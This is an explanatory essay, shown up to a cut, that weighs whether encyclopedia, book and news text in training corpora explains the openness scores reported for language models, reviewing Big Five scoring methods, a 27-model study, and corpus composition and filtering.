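# Does training text give language models an open personality? Encyclopedias, books, news and measured openness

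## Openness and the two ways of scoring it in a language model

Openness is a personality trait that covers curiosity, imagination, and interest in ideas and art. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and computing again. Some researchers report high openness scores for these models. *Eliciting Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Hilliard, Munoz and colleagues, 2024), a study of the prose of 27 models, suggests that models write and answer like open people because they learn from encyclopedias, books and news, which are intellectual and informative.

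"Personality" has a narrow meaning when researchers apply it to a language model. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, set aside whether models have emotions, self-awareness or consciousness, and ask only whether they show consistent patterns of behaviour. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, use the term "synthetic" personality throughout to mark the difference. Calling a model open in this sense describes a pattern in its output and implies nothing about inner experience. The pattern isn't fixed, since describing a character in the prompt reliably moves a model's test answers towards that character, according to the review of earlier work in *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026).

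### The Big Five and the two sides of openness

Openness is one of the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists use as a standard description of human personality. The other four are conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability). Psychologists arrived at these traits by studying which adjectives tend to go together when people describe one another. Each person falls somewhere on a scale for each trait.

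The Big Five Inventory (BFI) is a 44-item questionnaire that PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol* prints in full. Its openness items include "Is curious about many different things" and "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences". Agreeing with "Prefers work that is routine" lowers the openness score.

Psychologists agree on the trait more than on its name. Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, note that some colleagues prefer Intellect, while others prefer Imagination or Openness to Experience. They switched to Open-Mindedness, partly because lay readers tend to think "openness" means sociability.

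The disagreement has a real basis, because openness has at least two parts. DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson (2007), in *Between Facets and Domains*, analysed the answers of 481 adults to two long questionnaires and found two clusters within openness. One is intellect, an interest in ideas and reasoning, with items such as "Like to solve complex problems" and "Avoid philosophical discussions" (reverse-scored). The other is aesthetic, with items such as "Believe in the importance of art" and "Get deeply immersed in music". *Imagination as a Facet of Openness/Intellect* describes intellect as engagement with logical and causal patterns in abstract information, and the aesthetic side as engagement with patterns in what a person senses or perceives.

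Someone can score high on one facet and average on the other. In the two groups that DeYoung and colleagues tested, the correlations between the facets were only .33 and .37, so each facet accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in the other. Their method lowered the correlations somewhat, because they dropped items that fitted both facets about equally well, such as "Have a vivid imagination".

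The distinction matters here because an encyclopedia is much closer to the intellect facet than to the aesthetic one. Hilliard and colleagues suspected that intellect was behind the high scores, but a single openness score cannot confirm this, and questionnaires mix the two facets in different proportions. Three of the BFI's ten openness items concern art. A widely used 50-item questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) also has ten openness items, but none concern art and two concern vocabulary ("Have a rich vocabulary" and "Use difficult words"). A model that describes itself as bookish but not particularly fond of painting could therefore look more open on the IPIP questionnaire than on the BFI.

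### How developers make a language model

A language model learns from a body of text called its training corpus. For XLNet, one of the older models in Hilliard and colleagues' study, the corpus included Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages. Corpora have since grown much larger. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, learned from two trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

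Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a passage from the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable, and the process repeats across the corpus. Nobody specifies a personality at this stage, so any openness it produces is a by-product of predicting text.

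A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It mainly continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Researchers who want to test a base model therefore write the prompt as an unfinished text for the model to complete. Song, Gupta and colleagues, for example, end their prompt with "Answer: I choose option".

In post-training, developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, often written by people, and on judgments about which of several answers is better. They choose those examples and judgments with a character in mind, usually a helpful and agreeable one. An assistant's high openness could therefore come from the corpus, from post-training or from both, whereas a base model has learned only from the corpus.

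### The questionnaire score

A questionnaire score comes from a model's answers to personality test items. The researcher writes a prompt containing one item, an instruction and the answer scale, typically from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The model has to reply with a number.

Researchers can get a language model's answer to a questionnaire item in more than one way. Serapio-García and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted answers and record the most probable one. If a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 2, 5, 20, 45 and 28 per cent, they record a 4. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, instead draws an answer at random according to such probabilities in each of 30 fresh conversations and takes the mean, which would be near 3.9 in this example.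 The two methods can give different scores when a model's probabilities are spread widely.

Scoring works as it does for people. On a positively worded item the answer counts as it stands. On a negatively worded item the researcher reverses it by subtracting it from 6, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4. The score is the average of the results. Here is an invented set of answers to four real BFI items:

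| Item | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Is curious about many different things | 5 | 5 |
| Likes to reflect, play with ideas | 4 | 4 |
| Prefers work that is routine (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
| Has few artistic interests (reversed) | 3 | 3 |

The four values add up to 16, so the openness score is 16 ÷ 4 = 4.0. (The IPIP instructions use the sum, which ranks respondents in the same order if everyone answers every item.) A model that answered 3, 3, 1 and 1 would also score 4.0 by rejecting routine and claiming artistic interests, even though it showed no special interest in ideas.

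Reversed items reduce the effect of agreeing with every item. Someone who answered 5 to all four items above would score 5, 5, 1 and 1 after reversal, which averages to 3, the midpoint. The protection is weaker on the full BFI, whose openness scale has eight positively worded items and two negatively worded ones. Soto and John attribute the imbalance to English, which has many more adjectives for high than for low intellectual and creative interest.

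Whether 4.0 is a high score depends on the comparison. The midpoint of the scale is 3, but people on average rate themselves higher. On the 20-item openness scale of DeYoung and colleagues, samples of Oregon adults and Ontario undergraduates averaged 3.72 and 3.47, each with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a person from the average) of about half a point. A model that scored 4.0 on that scale would be about half a standard deviation above the Oregon average and one above the student average.

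### The text-classifier score

A text-classifier score comes from a second program that reads and scores what the model has written, using no test items when the measurement is made. Hilliard and colleagues' procedure matters most for the explanation.

The researchers began with prompts based on job interview questions, such as "tell me about yourself" or a question about strengths and weaknesses, and reworded each as an unfinished statement. Each model completed every prompt 1,000 times, in passages of up to 128 tokens. To score the passages, the researchers further trained small existing language models on *myPersonality*, a collection of Facebook users' status updates with personality test results that labeled each user high or low on each trait. This produced five classifiers, one per trait. The openness classifier gives the probability that a passage belongs with the writing of the high-openness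 group.

That probability expresses the classifier's confidence, not how open the writer is. A passage scored 0.9 does not necessarily come from a more open writer than one scored 0.7, since its wording may just be more typical of the high group. Individual words can strongly affect the score. Hilliard and colleagues found that "enjoy" and "challenging" substantially raised the conscientiousness estimate for one passage by Llama 2.

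One further step changes what the final number means. A prompt about imagination may look open before the model has added anything, so Hilliard and colleagues subtract the prompt's own score:

$$N = s(\text{completion}) - s(\text{prompt}) + 0.5$$

If the classifier gives a prompt 0.55 and the completion 0.62, the adjusted score is 0.57. An adjusted score of 0.5 means the classifier rated the completion exactly as open as its prompt, not that the completion shows average human openness. The adjusted score is no longer strictly a probability, since it can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

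Newer studies often replace the trained classifier with a large language model that follows written instructions. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) instructs the model to rate each trait from 1 to 5 based only on a dialogue, and to give a 3 where the evidence is unclear. It describes openness as "curious, creative, flexible, willingness to explore options". This description drops art and adds flexibility, so even two text-based scores may not measure quite the same trait.

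### One explanation, two claims

The questionnaire score measures how a model describes itself, while the text-classifier score measures how its prose reads. Interview prompts make this distinction slightly less clear because they also invite self-description, but the classifier scores only the wording of the reply, not whether the description is accurate. Each instrument also has faults that can raise openness scores for reasons unrelated to training text.

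The explanation therefore contains two claims. The first is that training on intellectual text makes a model's prose resemble that of open people. Imitation alone might produce this resemblance. A model that has learned the impersonal, noun-heavy style of encyclopedias may carry some of it into whatever it writes, and this may affect the openness score a classifier gives it.

The second claim is that the same training makes a model agree with statements that it is curious and likes to play with ideas. This claim needs an extra step, because an encyclopedia article has no narrator who rates their own curiosity. Perhaps models learn to describe themselves this way from memoirs, essays and forum posts, where bookish people do talk about themselves. But that is a different mechanism from imitating an informative style, so evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other.

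People's self-descriptions match their responses to everyday situations to some extent. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used data from people who had filled in questionnaires and rated how closely various replies to everyday questions matched their own thinking. Their questionnaire results helped predict which replies they identified with.

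The researchers then looked for the same link in eight language models. They ranked the Big Five within each model twice, first by questionnaire and then by the probability the model assigned to replies that people had tied to each trait. Two versions of the BFI gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of .77. The average correlation between the full BFI and the reply probabilities was .26, with single models ranging from −.50 to .90. With only five traits to rank, the figure for any one model is noisy, but the gap between the averages is larger than chance would easily produce. However, the comparison covers the order of all five traits, and the two measures might agree more or less closely on openness alone. It also uses the probability of prewritten replies, whereas a text classifier would score text the model wrote itself.

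Contreras compared 25 models using items about chatbot habits instead of the Big Five. Human raters and language-model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of .51, but the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only .09. Of the study's five traits, boldness is the closest to openness, and a high score means original, confident and opinionated. For boldness, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was .10. With only 25 models, the margin of error for that figure runs from −.33 to .47, so there could still be a moderate link between how original a model claims to be and how original people find its writing.

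## The claim and the study it came from

Hilliard and colleagues became interested in the personality of language models because of job interviews. Applicants use chatbots to prepare answers, and interviewers form an impression of an applicant's personality from those answers. If an applicant recites a chatbot's text almost unchanged, the interviewer is partly judging the chatbot's prose, so the researchers scored interview answers instead of giving the models a questionnaire.

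### Fifty prompts and 27 models

The 27 models come from seven families: six each from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama 2 and BLOOM (from an international research project), three each from Mistral AI and OPT (an older Meta family), two from Falcon, and one XLNet. Some are base models and others are chat or instruction-following versions. The researchers call a model small if it has at most 1.3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Nine are small, including XLNet, all three OPT models and three of the four GPT-2 models.

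Each model completed 50 prompts. The researchers adapted half of them from standard interview questions about the applicant's character, the workplace, strengths and weaknesses, plans for the future, and coping with pressure. Examples include "My hobbies are", "My weaknesses are" and "When I think of the future, I". The other half target the Big Five traits, with five prompts per trait. The openness prompts include "I think that art is" and "Trying new foods is something that I". People tend to show a trait more strongly in situations that give them a chance to express it, and the researchers wanted to see whether models do the same. They concluded that models do not, although in their results section they describe the larger models as more responsive to prompts that target a trait.

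Each model produced 1,000 completions per prompt, or 50,000 texts, for a total of 1.35 million across the study. The model drew each token at random from at most 40 likely candidates, so a prompt such as "My hobbies are" could produce a different text each time. Averaging over so many texts gives a stable estimate of a model's typical output on these prompts.

The researchers then ran their five Facebook-trained classifiers on the texts and adjusted each completion's score by subtracting its prompt's score and adding 0.5. Their company, Holistic AI, has publicly released the agreeableness classifier as *bert-base-uncased_cAGR_mypersonality*. Each trait has its own classifier, so a score of 0.45 for openness and the same score for extraversion don't necessarily mean that the two traits are equally strong.

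### The conjecture and its premises

Hilliard and colleagues write that all the small models are high in openness. The models learned from Wikipedia, books and news articles, "all of which are intellectual and informative materials". The researchers suggest that this text may itself be high in openness and that the models may reflect it. They word this as a conjecture and give it only a few lines in the paper. They did not score any training text for openness or group the models by training text.

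They said another possible reason was that their classifier was more accurate for openness than for the other traits. They also guessed that the intellect facet was responsible for the high scores, but left that question to future research.

Later work makes a broader claim with more confidence. *Humanity in AI* (2024) concludes from questionnaires and an analysis of models' writing that the personality of language models comes from their pretraining data. It adds that instruction data, which is used in post-training, can make a model more inclined to show a certain personality. Even if this is right about personality in general, it doesn't show which part of the corpus matters or whether that part raises openness.

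For the conjecture to explain high openness scores, all of the following have to be true:

1. Language models score high on openness.
2. Encyclopedias, books and news make up enough of the training corpus to shape how a model writes.
3. Text of this kind reads as more open than the rest of the corpus.
4. Next-word training carries that quality over into what a model writes about other things, such as its hobbies or its weaknesses.
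5. A model that learned from less of this text, and was otherwise the same, would score lower.
6. Post-training does not account for the high scores by itself.
7. The scores reflect the model's output and not a fault in the measuring instrument.

Hilliard and colleagues state only that the models score high on openness, that the corpus has intellectual content, and that the models' writing reflects this content. Their explanation also depends on premises they leave implicit. For instance, if post-training alone made chatbots sound curious, a high score would not be evidence of Wikipedia's influence.

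### How high the openness scores are

The researchers' main table gives each model's average score on each trait, apparently for the 25 standard interview prompts. Openness runs from 38.12 per cent (OPT-125M) to 51.91 per cent (GPT-3.5-Turbo). Agreeableness is much higher in every model, from 58.21 to 86.37 per cent. These seven models cover the range:

| Model | Openness (%) | Extraversion (%) | Agreeableness (%) |
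|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (chat) | 51.91 | 47.58 | 86.37 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 48.98 | 44.99 | 64.25 |
| XLNet-Base | 46.07 | 44.80 | 58.21 |
| Llama2-70B (base) | 44.94 | 46.54 | 66.32 |
| Falcon-7B (base) | 44.05 | 46.70 | 66.51 |
| GPT-2-Base | 42.01 | 43.00 | 61.90 |
| OPT-125M | 38.12 | 42.43 | 63.98 |

The scores are hard to reconcile with high openness and low extraversion. Openness exceeds extraversion in only seven of the 27 models. Six of those are chat-tuned (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, the three Llama 2 chat models and Mistral-7B-Instruct), and the seventh is XLNet. In 21 models, openness ranks fourth or fifth among the five traits. The small models, whose openness the conjecture was supposed to explain, average 41.3 per cent for openness, while the larger ones average 45.8.

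The percentages mean different things depending on whether they include the adjustment for the prompt. Those in the main table almost certainly do, although the researchers never say so outright. They call the percentages average probabilities in the caption, which sounds like raw classifier output. However, they use the same wording for a second table, on models that they or others had trained further on special texts, and one agreeableness score there is above 100 per cent. Only an adjusted score can be that high. The researchers also describe the adjustment as a general step in their method.

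If so, only GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo reach 50 per cent, the level of the prompts. The classifier rated the other 25 models' text as less open than the prompts, by about 12 points for OPT-125M. If the table contained raw probabilities instead, the scores would still not look high, because the classifier would have given those 25 models' writing, on average, less than an even chance of belonging with the high-openness group's.

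The prose could still be very open even if the adjusted score looks low. If the prompts averaged 85 per cent on openness and a model's completions averaged 77, the adjusted score would be 42 per cent, even though the classifier had rated the completions as very likely to come from open writers. Hilliard and colleagues do not list the prompts' own scores, so readers cannot recover the raw scores from the table. They also had no human comparison group. They suggest giving people the same prompts in a future study, which would show whether the models write more openly than applicants do.

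The results for the trait-specific prompts are somewhat more favourable to the claim. The second table gives them for two ordinary models, GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, as a baseline for the specially trained ones. GPT-2 scores 48.22 per cent on openness and GPT-J-6B scores 47.35. Both models score higher on openness than on any other trait except agreeableness. Both openness scores are still below 50, though, and five of the 25 prompts were meant to bring out openness.

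The researchers describe their results inconsistently. In the abstract and conclusion they report high openness and low extraversion, and their company's summary of the study repeats this. In the introduction they report high agreeableness, slightly lower extraversion and medium levels of the other traits, which would include openness. The introduction fits the main table better, at least for openness and agreeableness.

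Some of the confusion may come from a change of method. The researchers first tried an older program that produces continuous scores, but replaced it because it performed poorly. In parts of the paper they discuss scores on a scale from 1 to 5, which the main table does not use. In an appendix, they give the small models a median openness near 5 for prompts about future plans and about 3 for prompts about the applicant's character. The statement that small models are high in openness may be left over from the earlier analysis. Either way, the published averages do not establish the finding that the conjecture was meant to explain.

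### The best case: XLNet, GPT-2 and OPT

The conjecture could still explain why some models score higher than others. If encyclopedias, books and news make a model's prose read as more open, models trained on a larger share of such text should score higher, even if none scores high in absolute terms. Comparing XLNet, GPT-2 and OPT gives a rough check.

Comparing models also avoids the problem with the adjustment. Every model completed the same prompts, so the adjustment moves all the averages by the same amount. For two models A and B,

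$$N_A - N_B = (\bar{s}_A - \bar{p} + 0.5) - (\bar{s}_B - \bar{p} + 0.5) = \bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average classifier score of a model's completions and $\bar{p}$ is the average score of the prompts. The prompts drop out. XLNet's lead over GPT-2 is about four points whether or not the table is adjusted.

The three families learned from quite different text:

| Family | Openness (%) | Encyclopedias, books and news | Other text |
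|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 46.07 | Wikipedia, books and newswire, about 26% of the full corpus | Web pages |
| GPT-2 | 41.71 to 42.01 | No Wikipedia pages; share of news and books unknown | Web pages that Reddit users linked to |
| OPT | 38.12 to 39.34 | Wikipedia, books and news; shares unpublished | Reddit comments, subtitles, patents, mathematics, web pages |

The figure for XLNet comes from its developers' paper, *XLNet* (2019), which lists 2.78 billion tokens from Wikipedia, 1.09 billion from books and 4.75 billion from a newswire archive, out of 32.89 billion. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated highly enough. It then removed every Wikipedia page, according to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and publishes descriptions of them. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (*OPT*, 2022) trained OPT on all three kinds of text that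 the conjecture mentions, but they also included long chains of Reddit comments.

Some features of this comparison favour the conjecture. All three families are base models, so post-training can't explain the differences. Hugging Face, for example, describes GPT-2 as trained only on raw text, with no human labels. Size is an unlikely explanation too. The smallest GPT-2 and OPT models are about as big as XLNet-Base, and size makes little difference within each family. Openness scores differ by at most 0.3 points among the four GPT-2 models and 1.3 among the three OPT models, and the gaps between families are larger.

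XLNet's lead over GPT-2-Base is also largest on openness, at 4.1 points. It leads by 2.4 points on conscientiousness, 2.3 on emotional stability and 1.8 on extraversion, and scores 3.7 points lower on agreeableness. A general tendency to write smoother or more positive prose might raise scores on several traits, but it would not obviously raise openness the most. A defender of the conjecture could therefore argue that XLNet leads because it learned from encyclopedias and newswire, and that OPT comes last because casual Reddit conversation diluted its more intellectual text.

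OPT is the weak point in the claim. It learned from Wikipedia and GPT-2 did not, yet it scores lower. Nor can its low score be due to too little of the right material. *RoBERTa* (2019), the paper that introduced OPT's news collection, puts the original version at 76 gigabytes, and OPT's developers used an update with about two and a half more years of articles. XLNet's encyclopedia text, books and newswire total 29 gigabytes. The claim therefore holds only if the share of intellectual text matters and the amount does not. That is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues do not publish the shares, and GPT-2's corpus presumably contains plenty of news articles that Reddit users linked to, so nobody can rank the three corpora with confidence.

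Even XLNet's share is uncertain. The 26 per cent figure is for the corpus used to train the largest version of the model, but Hilliard and colleagues tested the smaller XLNet-Base. Hugging Face's *XLNet (base-sized model)* lists only books and Wikipedia as training data, while the developers' notes on their released code indicate the full corpus. Books and Wikipedia could therefore make up about a quarter of XLNet-Base's training data or all of it. Such gaps in documentation were common at the time. *On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) criticises the lack of transparency about training corpora, some of which were not publicly available or had no clearly stated size.

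XLNet is also trained differently. GPT-2 and OPT always predict the next word from the words before it, while XLNet predicts the words of a passage in a shuffled order, keeping track of where each word belongs. Given "New York is a city", it might predict "New" from "is a city", then "York" from "New" and "is a city". This teaches the model to use context from both sides of a word. But when it completes an interview prompt, it has only the words before the one it is predicting, so its prose could differ from GPT-2's for reasons unrelated to Wikipedia.

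A model's design can affect its performance even when the training text stays the same. The developers of XLNet trained a version on the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT, an earlier model from Google, with an almost identical training recipe. On a reading-comprehension exam, the XLNet version answered 77.4 per cent of the questions correctly and the best BERT version 75.1, a difference that had to come mostly from the design. The exam didn't measure openness, but Hilliard and colleagues have no similarly matched pair of models, so they cannot separate the effect of XLNet's corpus from that of its design.

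The other base models add little evidence about the claim. Falcon-7B was trained mostly on filtered web pages and scores 44.05 per cent, about halfway between GPT-2 and XLNet. The base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral score around 45 per cent, but their developers have not published what was in their training text. All of these models are also far larger than XLNet-Base.

That leaves three families, which can fall in only six orders. Even if XLNet, GPT-2 and OPT did fall in the order the conjecture predicts, a factor unrelated to the corpus would produce that order by luck about one time in six. The 50,000 texts per model make each model's average more precise, but the comparison still includes only three corpora, each tied to its own model design.

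## What training corpora contain, and whether that text reads as open

Encyclopedias, books and news can explain high openness scores only if they are common in the training text and read as more open than the rest of it. Some later models have much better documented corpora than XLNet, GPT-2 and OPT.

### Encyclopedias, books and news as a share of the corpus

According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, companies usually disclose basic facts about a training corpus, such as its size and main sources, but not its detailed composition. Only a few projects release all their training text. Most published figures on the share of each type of text in a corpus therefore come from smaller, open models, and the corpora behind the leading commercial models may be different.

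OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, together with smaller collections such as Wikipedia and books. Meta used a similar mixture for its first LLaMA model. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula, 2022) gives LLaMA's mixture as 82 per cent web pages, 4.5 per cent books, 4.5 per cent computer code, 2.5 per cent scientific papers and 2 per cent questions and answers from Stack Exchange. Wikipedia makes up the remaining 4.5 per cent, so Wikipedia and books together supplied about 9 per cent of the text.

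Wikipedia's share is far smaller in the corpus for Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 5.93 trillion tokens, of which Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply 0.04 per cent. *SwaFlow* (2026) trains a newer kind of language model on a slightly different version of the same corpus.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) lists four sources for its model's main training mix, none of which is Wikipedia or a book collection. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese corpus that is 3 per cent Wikipedia.

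| Corpus | General web pages | Wikipedia | Books | Other large sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 82% | 4.5% | 4.5% | Code (4.5%) |
| Olmo 3 | 76% | 0.04%, with Wikibooks | No separate entry | Academic documents (13.6%), code (6.9%) |
| OPEN-1B | About 80% | No separate entry | No separate entry | Code, mathematics, scientific papers |
| Manacá-1B | 73% | 3% | No separate entry | Legal documents (24%) |

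Wikipedia's share of training text has fallen because the rest of the text has grown. Olmo 3's developers used 2.51 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, close to the 2.78 billion that XLNet's developers took from Wikipedia in 2019 (the two teams split words into tokens differently). But the Olmo 3 corpus is about 180 times as large as XLNet's. Olmo 3's developers say that small sources, even valuable ones, may have little effect at this scale and are better saved for a later stage of training.

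None of the four corpora lists news separately, presumably because it is now collected with other web pages, but the amount can be large. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined OpenWebText, a public imitation of the Reddit-linked corpus used to train GPT-2. The ten most common sites, nearly all of them news outlets such as the BBC and the Guardian, supply almost 11 per cent of its documents. The researchers say mainstream news makes up the overwhelming majority of the corpus, though the figure for ten sites can't establish that. A general crawl probably contains less news than OpenWebText, since Reddit users share a lot of it.

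Books fit the description "intellectual and informative" less well than encyclopedias do. BookCorpus, which XLNet's developers used, consists of self-published novels. Books3, which Meta used for LLaMA, is much larger, and a preliminary analysis by Gururangan and colleagues found that its most common authors write mainly romance, mystery and children's books. Such books might contribute to the imaginative or aesthetic side of openness, but they only weakly support an explanation that relies on the intellect facet.

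### How far a small share can move the average

A small part of the corpus can still matter if it differs greatly from the rest. Suppose every kind of text has an openness score. The average for the corpus is then the sum of each kind's share, $w_i$, times its score, $s_i$:

$$\bar{O} = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Take a corpus with 9 per cent Wikipedia and books, as in LLaMA's. If that text scores 4.0 on a five-point scale and everything else scores 3.0, the average is

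$$0.09 \times 4.0 + 0.91 \times 3.0 = 3.09$$

Wikipedia and books raise the average by 0.09, which is their share times their one-point lead. That change is small, since people typically differ from the average by about half a point on DeYoung and colleagues' questionnaire.

In Olmo 3's training corpus, the same one-point lead for Wikipedia and Wikibooks would raise the average openness score by only 0.0004. Even if they scored 5 and all the other text scored 1, the increase would be 0.0016, so encyclopedias can't noticeably change the average.

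Olmo 3's corpus contains more informative text if academic writing counts. Academic PDFs collected by its developers make up 13.6 per cent of the corpus, and scientific papers from another collection make up a further 0.9 per cent. If this material scored one point higher on openness than the rest, it would raise the average by about 0.14, more than Wikipedia and books would with the same lead in LLaMA's corpus. Olmo 3 may therefore have learned from a lot of informative text, though mainly from academic writing rather than the encyclopedias, books and news that Hilliard and colleagues had in mind.

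An average over the whole corpus also ignores the order in which the model receives the text. Nvidia trains its Nemotron 3 models in two phases, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) says that the second phase shifts towards high-quality sources such as Wikipedia. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that, for a larger model, this shift comes after about 15 trillion tokens, three quarters of the way through pretraining.

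*ModernELECTRA* (2026) reports a similar shift, although its model classifies and compares texts instead of writing them. Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books, supply 0.3 per cent of the English text in the first stage, 4.7 per cent in the second and 10.1 per cent in the third. The later stages are short, so these sources make up only about 1 per cent of the total. That figure understates their influence if late text affects a model's style more than early text does.

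### Web pages that resemble reference works

Web pages may matter more than Wikipedia, because they make up about three quarters or more of the corpora in the table. Developers remove spam, duplicates and broken pages, and many then apply a quality filter, a program that scores each page to select which to keep. If filtering raised the average openness of Olmo 3's web pages by only 0.2 points, the corpus average would rise by 0.76 × 0.2, or about 0.15.

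GPT-3's filter gave high scores to pages that resembled a set of reference texts. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description by training a simple classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText from random Common Crawl pages. The classifier was right about 92 per cent of the time. They then used it to score articles from American high school newspapers, which vary widely in topic and style.

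The researchers estimated the effect of each feature in a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, holding the other features constant. Using "I", "we", "you" or similar pronouns lowered an article's quality score by about 5 percentage points, and doubling the article's length raised the score by 9. A filter like this therefore favours longer, more impersonal writing throughout the web portion of a corpus. A developer could leave out Wikipedia and still train on many pages that a Wikipedia-based filter had selected.

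But the filter seems to favor news more than the intellectual and artistic subjects that interest open people. Compared with articles about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher and those about sport 25 points higher, while those about music scored only 11 points higher and those about films 6.

Newer filters use other standards. Most of ModernELECTRA's first-stage text comes from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier rated as educational. OPEN-1B's developers use the same collection. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, used web pages that a classifier had ranked in the top 10 per cent for quality.

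Olmo 3's developers trained their filter on different examples of good text, including collections of chatbot conversations, instructions with answers, and answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They sorted web pages into 20 quality levels within each of 24 topics and repeated the better pages more often. A page can score well by explaining something clearly, even if it sounds nothing like an encyclopedia.

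Some researchers have used a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports an experiment in which the instructions asked for clear, well-structured English in the style of sources such as Wikipedia. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes Portuguese web pages that a model rewrote in four styles, one of them encyclopedic. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion tokens of web text in teaching formats, nearly 200 times as much text as Olmo 3's developers took from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

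These examples come from research on training data, but developers of large models have also adopted the practice. Filtered and synthetic web pages make up about 49 per cent of the first training phase of Nemotron 3 Ultra and 38 per cent of the second. A table of named sources would show very little encyclopedia text in such a corpus, even if much of the web text had taken on an informative style.

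Filtering and rewriting also make it harder to separate the influence of the corpus from that of post-training. A filter that favors chatbot-like answers brings more of that style into pretraining, and so does rewriting by a model that has already had post-training, as in the Portuguese experiment. Nvidia's pretraining text also includes example answers of the kind developers use for post-training. A recent base model may therefore pick up some of an assistant's manner before its own post-training begins.

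### The words that open people use

Informative text may be common in training corpora, but it would have to read as open to give a model an open personality. Researchers look for signs of openness in writing by comparing people's scores on a personality test with the words they use.

Among several hundred bloggers, those who scored higher on openness used more articles such as "the" and "a" (a correlation of .20), more prepositions (.17), longer words (.26) and fewer pronouns (−.21). They were also more likely to write "culture", "century", "literature", "universe" and "poet", and wrote less about home, family and food. Each correlation is modest, but 393 individual words were related to openness, compared with fewer than 30 each for neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness.

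In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) studied a much larger group, about 73,000 Facebook users. Frequent use of articles ("a", "an" and "the") was again a strong sign of openness, which the researchers take to mean that open people use more nouns. Open people also tended to use words such as "music", "art", "writing", "dream" and "universe" more often, while less open people tended to use more abbreviations such as "2day" and "ur".

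The researchers then predicted the test scores of people they had set aside. Their predictions correlated with openness at .42, higher than for any other Big Five trait. This correlation accounts for about 18 per cent of the differences in openness between people, so even thousands of words from one person give only a rough idea of that person's openness.

When Schwartz and colleagues compared their Facebook results for standard word categories with those from the bloggers, about half of the openness results pointed in the opposite direction, the least agreement for any of the five traits. If cues can reverse between blogs and Facebook, they may be even less reliable for encyclopedia articles or a language model's interview answers.

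Schwartz and colleagues took their Facebook data from *myPersonality*, the same project that supplied the training data for Hilliard and colleagues' classifiers, so the openness classifier probably learned many of the same cues. It might therefore give a high score to prose with many nouns, few abbreviations and a cultured vocabulary, even if the text shows no curiosity.

What people read may also be related to openness. Hofmann, Jansen and colleagues (*Individual Text Corpora Predict Openness, Interests, Knowledge and Level of Education*, 2024) collected the Google search histories of 214 German speakers and downloaded the pages these people had searched for, an average of about five million words per person. For each person, the researchers trained a small model that represents each word by the words that appear near it. They used the model to measure how close the person's most frequent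 words were to words that describe openness, such as "wise", and used the results to predict questionnaire scores.

The model the researchers selected explained 35 per cent of the variation in openness among 35 people kept out of training. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10 to 60 per cent. An average of 100 similar models explained 20 per cent. Individually, those models' predictions correlated with openness at only .28 on average, equivalent to about 8 per cent of the variation. The researchers had also used all 214 people to choose the words for prediction, so some information about the test group may have leaked into the model, though they think this is unlikely to explain their results.

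The people in this study chose what they searched for, so its link between a large body of text and their openness may not carry over to language models. An open person may look up philosophy because they are already curious, whereas a language model does not choose its training text. The result suggests that open people seek out certain text, but it does not show whether learning from that text would make a person or a program more open.

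### Curiosity and informative style

Several of the cues in open people's writing are also ordinary features of informative prose. An encyclopedia article has many nouns, and therefore many articles and prepositions. It rarely says "I" or "you", uses long words and often mentions centuries, literature or culture. Two invented sentences show how style and curiosity can come apart:

- "I spent all day at the museum because I love old maps."
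- "The museum holds a collection of maps from the sixteenth century."

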